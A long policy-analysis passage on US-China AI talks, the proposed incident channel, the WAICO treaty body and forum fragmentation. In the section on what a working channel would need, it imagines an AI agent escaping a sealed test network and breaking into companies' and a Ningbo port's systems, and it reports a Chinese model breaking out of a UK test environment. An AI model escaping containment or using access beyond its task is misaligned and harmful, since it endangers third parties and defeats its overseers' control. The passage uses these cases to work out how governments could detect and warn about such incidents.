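Even if scientists agree on what counts as a runaway AI system, only governments can promise to warn each other about one. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The meeting followed an understanding that Presidents Xi and Biden had reached in San Francisco.

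Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Yang brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission, and the cyberspace regulator, which leads on China's binding AI rules. The regulator's presence made Geneva a better place to discuss Chinese rules than Bletchley Park, where a vice minister of science had spoken for China.

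Each delegation explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. The account from China's foreign ministry mentions no joint measure and no date for a second meeting.

### How the talks resumed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new government dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May (South China Morning Post, 2026).

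US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying that the United States would put its best practices and values into the work and "then roll those out to the world". He was thinking of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and expected similar advances from Google and OpenAI.

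Each side told its public that its own strength had made the talks possible. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

The first exchange took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Chinese commerce ministry said it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

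Bessent and He far outrank the officials who met in Geneva, and both can take a problem to their presidents. But if the same people negotiate about tariffs, chips and AI incidents in trade talks, either side can hold back cooperation on one to get something on another. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A warning system should keep working if the truce collapses, because each government would be most inclined to suspect the other then.

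### The American and Chinese accounts of September

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel during the state visit, which ended on 25 September. That night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The American column below follows its points as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese column combines the foreign ministry's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, with the dialogue's Chinese name, given in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

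| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" but continues to say "artificial intelligence" |
| Subjects | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
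| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The two accounts differ mainly over the name. The White House claimed an agreement to use "super intelligence", but Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. It said AI technology keeps developing and all parties could seek consensus on the wording.

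The English term "superintelligence" could cause confusion about which incidents the channel covers, though the Chinese wording is less ambiguous. Researchers generally use the term for a system far more capable than any human, and by that definition there has been no superintelligence incident yet. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so it presumably intends the channel to cover today's models as well.

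Both governments committed to very little. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views", which does not oblige anyone to test a model, share a result or change a rule. The day after the visit, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had rejected global governance in New Delhi, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

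### What the incident channel leaves open

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

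Descriptions of the threshold also vary. The American proposal before the summit covered threats to national security, while Bessent later spoke of "serious incidents". United Daily News describes a channel for major emergencies, and the Chinese foreign ministry spoke simply of AI-related incidents. A chatbot that leaks a million customers' addresses is an AI-related incident and probably a serious one, but hardly a threat to national security. Officials in the two capitals could disagree about whether such an event met the threshold and each believe they had kept the agreement.

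The two armed forces' arrangement for encounters between their ships and aircraft is more developed than the AI channel, which has no published rules. Officers meet every year to review how both sides have followed the arrangement's written rules of behaviour. They did so in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and also agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). Written rules don't prevent every dangerous encounter, but they at least let officers discuss afterwards which rule someone broke.

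### Bessent's plan to compare testing practices

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in more detail to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

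Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology. Testing does not appear in the September accounts, so it was a new and more specific subject. However, China had not publicly promised such an exchange.

Such an exchange would give Beijing some of what it misses by not belonging to the testing network. It would be one of the safer forms of cooperation, but its value depends on how much the officials share. If the Americans share only principles that their standards agency has already published, the Chinese will learn nothing new. They would learn more if both sides tested the same open-weight model and compared their logs, as the network's members did in its pilot.

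Abiri proposes that the next round address what developers must do before they release a system, which is a more ambitious subject. To agree on this, Washington would have to accept duties for American companies that it has so far mostly left to voluntary agreements. China would have to add tests for the dangers that worry the Americans, because its mandatory tests mainly cover forbidden political content.

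### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they talked for about an hour and were warm in public despite new American restrictions on renting advanced chips. Xi asked that the two countries work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

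Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Headlines such as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrast his position with Xi's, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also treats the two as different approaches to governance.

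The contrast between Xi and Trump is smaller than the headlines suggest. Xi was asking for coordination between their two countries, while Trump was rejecting rules for all countries and had no objection in principle to a bilateral arrangement. After the summit, Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 20 November he announced an agreement with Xi on some "joint guardrails".

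The only guardrail anyone has described concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents want a person involved in every military decision that AI makes, and do not want AI to carry out major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

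VOA notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xinhua's phrase about human control is compatible with it, but much more general. Bessent's own description is ambiguous, since its first half covers all military decisions and its second only major actions. He also did not say how much a human must do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's list of forty targets is involved in the decision but can hardly check the list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

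Neither country has made clear what the understanding would change. Both declined to endorse the declaration on military AI in A Coruña in February. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills to preserve human judgement in the armed forces have not become law, according to Frudd. Still, Trump and Xi have given later negotiators a one-sentence understanding to start from, which they could first put in writing.

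### The exchange planned for 27 November

United Daily News reports that the two governments set their next AI exchange for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations. Their teams had held several rounds of preparatory talks, online and in person, on the agenda, subjects and attendees. On 24 November, Abiri's article described the exchange as upcoming that month.

The list of participants will help show how serious the exchange is. If the Chinese side again includes the cyberspace regulator, as it did in Geneva, the Americans can talk to the people who write the rules for Chinese developers. A delegation of only trade officials could agree to set up a hotline, but would have to refer most technical questions back to their government.

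### What a working channel would have to do

Suppose a developer in California gives an AI agent a hacking exercise on a sealed network late on a Saturday. The agent finds a badly configured server, reaches the open internet and breaks into several companies' systems in search of tools for its task. Eleven hours later it is inside the computers that schedule the cranes at a port in Ningbo. Nobody in the US government ordered this or knows about it.

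First, Washington has to learn of the escape. The developer may notice it on Sunday morning and spend the day trying to fix the problem quietly. Governments can tell each other only what they know, so each country needs a domestic rule that makes developers report an escape within, say, two hours. The port needs a similar duty to report the intrusion to the Chinese authorities.

An American duty officer then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to send a message. If the threshold is "threats to national security", she might wait until she knows what the agent has done at the port. A simpler test would be whether an agent has entered a foreign system without permission and the developer cannot confirm that it has stopped. The officer could apply that test within minutes, before anyone understands the damage.

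By now it is the middle of the night in China, and a trade official in Beijing who is sent the warning may not see it until morning. The warning needs to go to a recipient who is on duty at all hours and can contact both the port and China's national computer emergency response centre. The two offices should also test the line regularly and agree in advance on technical terms in both languages.

The hardest part is deciding what to include in the warning. The Chinese team needs to know when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it is using, which accounts it has stolen and how to cut it off. The team does not need the model's parameters or the full record of the model's reasoning. But if the agent entered through an unknown flaw in the port's software, the Americans would have to reveal a flaw that attackers could also use against other targets. They could first name the program to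 disconnect and explain the flaw once the program's manufacturer has a fix.

Beijing also has to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had attacked the port on purpose could also call it an accident. A warning sent before port staff notice anything is more credible than an explanation afterwards, and the developer's logs could support it. The developer would be reluctant to give those logs to Chinese officials, so the two governments might agree beforehand on a short extract showing the task the agent received and the commands it ran.

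Stopping the agent takes work in both countries. The developer shuts it down in California, while the port changes its passwords and looks for programs that the agent left behind. Each side then confirms that it has finished. If the Chinese team still sees suspicious connections after the American team has reported success, either a copy is running somewhere or a different attacker is involved, and both teams need to know quickly. Some weeks later, they should exchange an account of what caused the incident and what the developer has changed, because the same server setting may otherwise let another agent out.

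The reverse case, in which the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model, is harder. Someone in a third country might download the model and, months later, start an agent that breaks into a hospital in Ohio. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that each side should warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". But the Chinese developer would not know that the agent existed, so Beijing could not warn anyone. Washington would instead notify Beijing, which could help mainly by asking the developer about the model's weaknesses.

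### What the two governments can and cannot settle

Direct talks suit this kind of problem better than a summit does. The United States and China can agree on a threshold without the approval of ninety other governments, and they can exchange confidential details that no host would put in a summit declaration. If one side stops sending warnings, the other can do the same, which gives both a reason to keep sending them.

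China also takes part in the dialogue on better terms than it has at any of the summits. Its vice premier co-leads the talks with the US treasury secretary, and no host can keep him out of a session. He can object to wording before anyone adopts it. In that respect the dialogue comes closer to giving China meaningful participation than Bletchley Park or Seoul did, although so far it has given China no specific duties.

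However, the arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This dependence is a good reason to put the channel's rules in writing and have permanent officials run it.

The dialogue excludes other states, even when an incident happens to them. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have carried a warning between the British testers and the Chinese developer. If the agent from California had also entered the power grid of Meridia, the invented state outside the testing network, neither government would have promised to tell the grid's operator.

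Other governments may also dislike the rules that come out of the talks. If American practices were rolled out to the world, as Bessent wishes, these governments would be roughly where China was in Seoul, invited to carry out a programme others had written. Britain and Singapore have testers who could improve such rules, and countries that mostly use foreign models know more about how those models fail in their own languages and industries.

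Washington and Beijing could at least improve the warnings by agreeing that whenever one of them sends an alert, it also notifies any other country whose systems the agent has entered. The notice could contain just the addresses to block and a contact for questions. Meridia's grid operator would then know what to disconnect, and neither government would have to accept the global regulation that Trump rejects.

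## Competing forums and the effects of fragmentation

Governments now discuss advanced AI through the channel between Washington and Beijing, at the AI summits, in the G7, at the United Nations and in a new organisation in Shanghai. Political scientists use the term fragmentation when several forums deal with one subject but have different members, rules and aims. Critics worry that fragmentation lets governments avoid commitments and leaves some countries without information they need. Others think that several forums can achieve more than a single forum could. China's case helps to test both views because China has no seat in some of these forums and has founded one itself.

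### The forums and their members

China is not a member of the G7, whose main contribution on frontier AI is the voluntary code of conduct for developers that the leaders at the Seoul summit backed. In June 2026 the G7 debated trusted partners' access to American models. Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models that same month, so even close allies had reason to raise the subject. China took no part in the debate and had less to lose, since American companies already restricted access from China.

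China is not a member of Pax Silica either, the American-led group on chip supply chains. The group's work affects who can train a frontier model, but has little to do with what the model might do afterwards. India joined Pax Silica during the New Delhi summit, to which it had invited China. A government can evidently work with both sides in the same week.

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments discuss policy. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that neither body can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Frontier risks also compete with other subjects for attention at the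 UN. Brookings reported that governments put capacity-building first in the consultations before the July meeting.

China's own project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai.

| Forum | United States | China | Power to bind | Does it deal with frontier risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Yes | Yes | Political declarations | Centrally at first, barely since Paris |
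| US-China dialogue | Yes | Yes | Exchange of views | Yes, including serious incidents |
| UN Dialogue and panel | Yes, as a UN member | Yes, as a UN member | None | As one subject among many |
| Testing network | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| G7 | Yes | No | Voluntary code for developers | Yes |
| Pax Silica | Yes | No | Political declaration | No |
| WAICO | No | Yes | Treaty, with few known duties | In general terms |
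| Paris Call of November 2026 | No | No | Political promise | Yes, through common evaluations |
| European Union | No | No | Law | Yes |

The United States and China are both present in three of these forums, but none of the three can bind them. The EU can enforce its AI Act against American and Chinese companies that sell there, although neither government had a vote on the law. No forum can yet set enforceable limits on frontier models for both countries.

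The table could be much longer. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group, has its own AI declaration, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. The declaration names the leaders of nine countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Pakistan. All nine have also signed the WAICO agreement, so they have promised each other cooperation on AI at least twice. India also belongs to the organization, but it is not among the nine and has not appeared in the published lists of WAICO signatories.

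### What the WAICO agreement contains

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

According to Magliveras's article-by-article account of the agreement, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop people-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, to make AI technology more accessible, and to address risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian uses and lists its functions, which include building a platform to match supply and demand among members. A health ministry in Zambia that wants software to read X-rays, for example, could use the platform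 to find a supplier in Hangzhou. WAICO is also supposed to coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, help members build their own AI capacity, and support open-source development.

The agreement creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions, elects a chairperson each year with regard to geographical balance, and may set up further bodies. At least two-thirds of the members must attend its plenary sessions. Members first seek consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide.

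If all 38 current signatories join the organisation, a meeting will need 26 members present, and 18 of them will be enough to carry a decision. (Magliveras gives a minimum of 13 votes for the original 29 signatories, but two-thirds of the 20 members needed for a meeting is 14.) Nothing in his account suggests that China has a veto. Its influence will probably come from hosting the headquarters and from being, as The Indian Express points out, the only member with notable AI capabilities.

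WAICO needs only three ratifications to come into existence. Magliveras worries that a tiny membership could then take decisions meant for a global organisation. With three members, two could hold a valid meeting, and one could decide a matter if the other abstained.

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026, and Russia has accepted the agreement by government decree. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business news site, reports that both the decree and the agreement take effect on 26 November. That date probably applies only to the decree, because the agreement needs three states to take effect and China and Russia are only two. The Indian Express was therefore premature in describing WAICO as operational in July.

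Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with ten contribution classes and a further one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from companies, individuals, international organisations and other governments. The Council must approve these outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. Alibaba, for example, could pay for a training programme in Senegal, but the Council would first have to judge whether the company was also buying influence.

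In Magliveras's account, a member's clearest duty is to pay its contribution. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes any contributions it has not paid. He mentions no duty to test a model, report an incident or withhold a dangerous system. He thinks WAICO could later adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but cites no article that would give the Council such power over members' domestic rules.

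### Did the 29 founding signatories include China?

Most of the evidence indicates that 29 countries signed the agreement, including China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the total as 29 and says that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Tatar-inform, a Russian news agency, counts Russia, China and 27 others, and 360.ru names the 27. The Indian Express, however, wrote that 29 countries signed "along with China", which would make 30.

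The regional totals match this count. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports ten African and twelve Asian signatories. The 27 names include ten African countries but only eleven Asian ones, so the twelfth must be China. The remaining seven are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

The Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai (2026).

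### Do states choose the forum that asks least of them?

A government that faces a demanding rule in one forum can decline it, sign something easier in another and still claim to be cooperating. If enough governments do this, the forum with the demanding rule may weaken it to keep its members. Having several forums would then lower standards even if no government openly opposed high ones.

The choice of forum probably did not cause China to decline the blueprint from the 2024 military AI summit in Seoul, though it made the refusal easier to defend. China preferred to work through the UN, but when the UN took up AI and nuclear weapons, China withheld its support there too.

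The United States has behaved similarly within the summit series. It refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was issued under a different host and omitted the words the United States had reportedly disliked.

Other countries have accepted both the more demanding and the less demanding texts. Indonesia and Kenya signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, with its plan for thresholds on severe risks, and later became founding members of WAICO. Kenya also belongs to the testing network. Neither country has many frontier developers to restrain, so the Seoul statement required little change from them. Their choices suggest that governments can belong to several forums, but are weaker evidence that governments would accept a demanding rule when an easier one was available.

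Forums are also hard to rank by how much they require of governments. WAICO is a treaty organisation with annual dues, so it imposes more legal obligations than any of the AI summits, but it seems to require less on frontier safety than the Seoul statement did.

### Do technical standards and tests diverge?

Suppose WAICO and the testing network each adopt a test for whether an AI agent leaks customers' data. A bank in Nairobi wants to buy an agent that behaved safely in 92 per cent of tasks in the first test and 71 per cent in the second. The first test may have had easier tasks, or its judges may have been more lenient. Kenya's membership of both organisations doesn't help the bank interpret the scores unless somebody has compared the two tests.

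The two forums could produce separate standards, because both work on common methods. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems interoperable among WAICO's main functions. Chinese companies would have a commercial interest in standards that suit their products. If WAICO members' ministries wrote these standards into their purchasing rules, a foreign supplier might have to pass a second set of tests.

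Governments already use different computing thresholds to decide which models need special attention. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. China's draft export controls use a threshold of 10²⁶ as one of three tests. The largest known Chinese training runs are above the European threshold but well below the Chinese one.

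Competing forums probably did not cause this difference. The two numbers serve different purposes, since the EU wants to impose safety duties on developers and China wants to control exports. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also used 10²⁶, as the threshold above which developers had to report to the US government. China therefore chose the same number as the United States without a shared forum, while the EU and the United States chose different numbers despite working together in the G7.

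A shared forum doesn't guarantee agreement either. The testing network's pilot produced differing scores, but members could find the cause by reading each other's logs. The network and China have no such procedure, which is more concerning than the existence of two sets of standards. However, the network publishes its general methods, and both China and the United States take part in the International Organization for Standardization, which issues standards on AI. Some divergence is likely, but governments can limit it if their testers compare results.

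### Who bears the cost of attending?

In July 2026 the UN held its Global Dialogue in Geneva, China held the signing ceremony and the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the testing network met in Seoul. Kenya had reason to send officials to all three cities. The United States and China had reason to attend some of these meetings too, but they have far more officials to send.

Suppose a small ministry has three people who understand AI policy well and three meetings to attend in one month. Each meeting takes one of them two weeks of preparation and a week of travel, so the three meetings take nine weeks of work. The officials have about thirteen weeks of working time between them that month, so the meetings use more than two-thirds of it, leaving little for writing domestic rules or dealing with a failed model in a local hospital. The ministry could skip the preparation, but its delegates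 would then have little influence on the texts.

Some small states have found a cheaper way to join. Of the eight countries that signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six had diplomats already posted to Beijing sign for them. The graded contributions should also keep membership costs down for poorer countries. But negotiating in a standards committee requires more knowledge of AI than signing a finished text.

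Several forums may also give small states more influence than a single one would. Of WAICO's 29 original signatories, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Without another forum, Laos, Lesotho and most of the others would often not have been invited at all. According to Mail.ru, the Kazakh government said it was joining for access to good practice and to narrow the technology gap. A country whose support both China and the United States want can also ask each of them for better terms.

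A single forum would save these ministries work only if it covered the subjects they care about. Many might gain more from coordinated scheduling, which lets a delegation attend two meetings while paying for one flight. The General Assembly planned the first UN Dialogue to run back-to-back with the AI for Good conference in Geneva, and Switzerland intends to do the same with its AI summit in 2027.

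### Do warnings fail to reach the countries affected?

A dangerous model can spread to other countries before a warning about it reaches them. Institutes in the testing network may tell one another about a weakness, and the United States may one day alert China to an escaped agent, but neither arrangement requires anyone to tell Meridia, a hypothetical state whose power grid the weakness threatens. Joining WAICO would not fill this gap, because the other members might not receive the warning and have no known duty to pass it on.

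The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models shows how little outsiders may learn about a suspected safety problem. Foreign companies and governments lost access to Claude Fable 5 over a suspected weakness in its safeguards, but published reports do not describe any warning that would have helped them check their own systems. Many were in allied countries, and several of their governments belonged to the testing network, but shared membership did not protect them from the restriction on information that resulted from Washington's decision.

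A country could plausibly suffer an attack because another forum withheld a warning, but the size of this danger is unknown. There is no published case of this, though one would be hard to discover because the victim would have to learn later that the warning had existed.

Existing arrangements may pass on some of these warnings. National computer emergency response teams already exchange information about ordinary software flaws, and many of the flaws an AI agent exploits would be ordinary ones. A team in Meridia can block a malicious address without belonging to any AI forum, but it is less likely to hear about a dangerous capability that nobody has yet used, such as a model's ability to find new weaknesses in power-grid software.

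More forums could help, because a country that belongs to two can pass information between them. Kenya, for example, might pass a warning from the testing network to WAICO if the institute that found the problem allowed it. At present this would depend on the goodwill of the officials involved. A duty to notify any country whose systems are at risk would help more than merging the forums, and governments could adopt it in each forum separately.

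### Would one organisation do better?

A single world organisation for AI could in principle remedy much of this fragmentation, but governments would first have to create it and agree on its rules. It could have one set of tests, one office to receive warnings and one calendar of meetings, and no government could avoid its rules by joining a rival organisation. However, in the New Delhi Declaration, ninety governments agreed on little about severe risks, even though the text imposed no enforceable duties. A smaller group might agree on more, but it would exclude many of the countries that use the models.

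Small forums can usually start faster. The testing network first met six months after leaders in Seoul announced the goal of creating it. At the UN, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 but did not set the terms for the new panel and Dialogue until August 2025. The Dialogue first met eleven months later. A treaty can take longer. The Council of Europe concluded a convention on AI, human rights and democracy in 2024, and by August 2026 no state had ratified it, according to Magliveras.

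WAICO went from proposal to signature in slightly less than a year, even with 29 founding members. It moved quickly because China led the project, few of the founders had frontier developers to protect, and the agreement left many details for the Council to settle. These same qualities may make it less useful against dangerous models.

Separate forums can also try different methods. The testing network runs joint exercises, while the US-China dialogue is trying to set up a channel for incidents. Officials could later copy whichever works, but they will learn from these experiments only if members publish what went wrong, as the network did when it reported faults in its own test environment.

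The best argument for several forums is that work can continue in one when it stops in another. After Seoul, the summit declarations no longer included the plan to set thresholds for severe risks, but the testing network kept measuring dangerous behaviour. American and Chinese officials met on AI in May 2024 and did not agree on a new dialogue until May 2026. In the meantime, scientists from both countries signed joint statements on red lines. If all this work had depended on one organisation, a change of host or government could have ended it.

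Governments rarely close a forum that has stopped producing results, so officials may keep attending it for years. Magliveras criticizes the UN for this, describing it as lost in "myriad meaningless (but highly paid) discussions". He thinks AI needs global rules, and that the UN's failure to make them has left an opening for newcomers such as WAICO.

On current evidence, the number of forums does less harm than the lack of connections between them. Two testing bodies that share logs can check each other's work, and two warning systems that share alerts can cover more countries than one. China and the testing network currently share neither logs nor alerts.

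### Did China's partial exclusion cause WAICO?

WAICO can be read as China's response to its treatment at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Western governments kept China out of the leaders' sessions and the testing network, and China then set up its own organisation. Xi Jinping encouraged this reading when he told the conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

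However, Beijing's preference for other forums predates the network. It launched its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but he was a guest speaker at the event and so was unlikely to attribute the organisation to resentment.

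Exclusion could have been a cause of the initiative, even though China published it before the summit. British newspapers had reported in September 2023 that China might attend only half of the summit, and China Daily had already objected, so Chinese officials knew about the likely restrictions when they published the initiative. But they are unlikely to have developed their whole position on equal rights and the UN within a month in response to those restrictions.

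The Indian Express compares WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the BRICS bank, which China and its partners created to reduce the dominance of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). China already belonged to both older institutions when it helped create the new ones, but it had complained that its share of the votes was too small. This precedent suggests that a seat in the testing network would not have been enough to prevent WAICO's creation, but leaves open whether a real say over the agenda would have been.

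WAICO's functions also make it a poor substitute for the network. If Beijing had mainly wanted to replace what it was missing, the agreement would probably have given prominence to joint testing of advanced models. Instead, WAICO's functions centre on access, capacity-building, standards and open-source development. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as a response to developing countries that want to close the digital divide, and a foreign ministry spokesman said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with these countries. Governments often describe their own motives favourably, but this stated purpose matches both WAICO's functions and its list of signatories.

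The United States made the project easier through its own conduct. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris summit statement. On 22 July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN agency whose members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Li proposed WAICO four days later. The withdrawal helped China present itself as the more dependable partner, though it did not prompt the proposal, which Chinese officials must have prepared before the announcement.

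The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 probably helped in the same way. The Indian Express cites it as a reason developing countries fear that safety could become a pretext for denying them technology. The suspension came eleven months after Li's proposal and a month before the signing, so it could have influenced some signatories but not the proposal itself.

Partial exclusion gave Beijing a grievance and a good argument to use with other governments. It was probably a minor cause of WAICO, which China would likely have founded even with a seat in the testing network. Exclusion may have had more effect on how the two bodies relate. If Chinese testers had been working with the network since 2024, WAICO's members could have started from methods both groups already used. They now have to decide whether to adopt the network's published methods or write their own.

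## Would fuller inclusion make frontier AI safer?

If Chinese testers had joined the testing network in 2024, they and their Western colleagues would probably share more methods today, but it is less clear whether frontier AI would be any safer. Inclusion protects people only if it leads a developer to fix or withhold a dangerous model it would otherwise have released, or helps a government learn of a danger in time to act.

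### The arguments for inclusion

The simplest argument for fuller inclusion is that rules don't cover the danger if they don't apply to a leading developer. Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim, writing for GovAI before the Bletchley Park summit, expected global AI governance to fail if it never included China, since irresponsible AI policies there could threaten every other country. They thought export controls would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models.

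In *The West is debating AI's future with half the world absent*, Huang and Anseel (2026) put China's share of frontier model development at roughly half. Other estimates are much lower, partly because people disagree about how close to the best a model must be to count as frontier. But the case for including China doesn't depend on its share, because even one capable developer outside the rules can undermine them, especially if it gives its models away.

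Another argument is that rivals skimp on safety when they can't see each other's conduct. Suppose a company in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou both want to spend three months testing a new model for hacking skills. Neither loses much if both run the tests, but if each suspects the other of skipping them, both may release early. The scientists who met near Oxford in 2023 wanted governments to restrain such competition, and Jin Liang of Beijing Daily described the same fear between armed forces.

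Fuller inclusion would ease the race between American and Chinese developers only if it let each side see the other's tests. Even then, a company that learned its lead was four months, rather than the ten it had assumed, might test less. Inclusion also wouldn't slow the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are already subject to the same government.

Garfinkel and Heim also expected China to adopt rules more readily if it had helped create them. They warned that Chinese policy would lose its "plasticity" as Beijing wrote its own rules. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) similarly suggests that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration because Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as Western-centric. This explanation fits the Ministerial Statement better, because China was not invited to the session that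 adopted the Declaration.

China's later conduct gives the argument about authorship some support. It signed the New Delhi text, which a Chinese expert had helped prepare, though that text asked for very little. But it withheld its support from a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, despite having a full seat at the UN. Including China in the drafting probably helps when Beijing has no strong reason to refuse, but much less when it does.

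Brookings thought Beijing had probably let Zhipu AI accept the company commitments in Seoul to test what would happen if leading Chinese companies signed such commitments. If so, the result was discouraging, since Washington later put Zhipu on the Entity List.

### How long a safeguard lasts without China

A safeguard adopted only by Western developers stops protecting people once a Chinese company releases an equally capable open-weight model without it. Suppose that on 1 January all Western developers fit their new models with a safeguard that stops the models from breaking into hospital computers. These models have already found flaws in the systems of 1,000 hospitals, and engineers can repair 100 hospitals a month, so the repairs will take ten months. If the Chinese model is released before then, anyone can use it to attack the hospitals still waiting for repairs.

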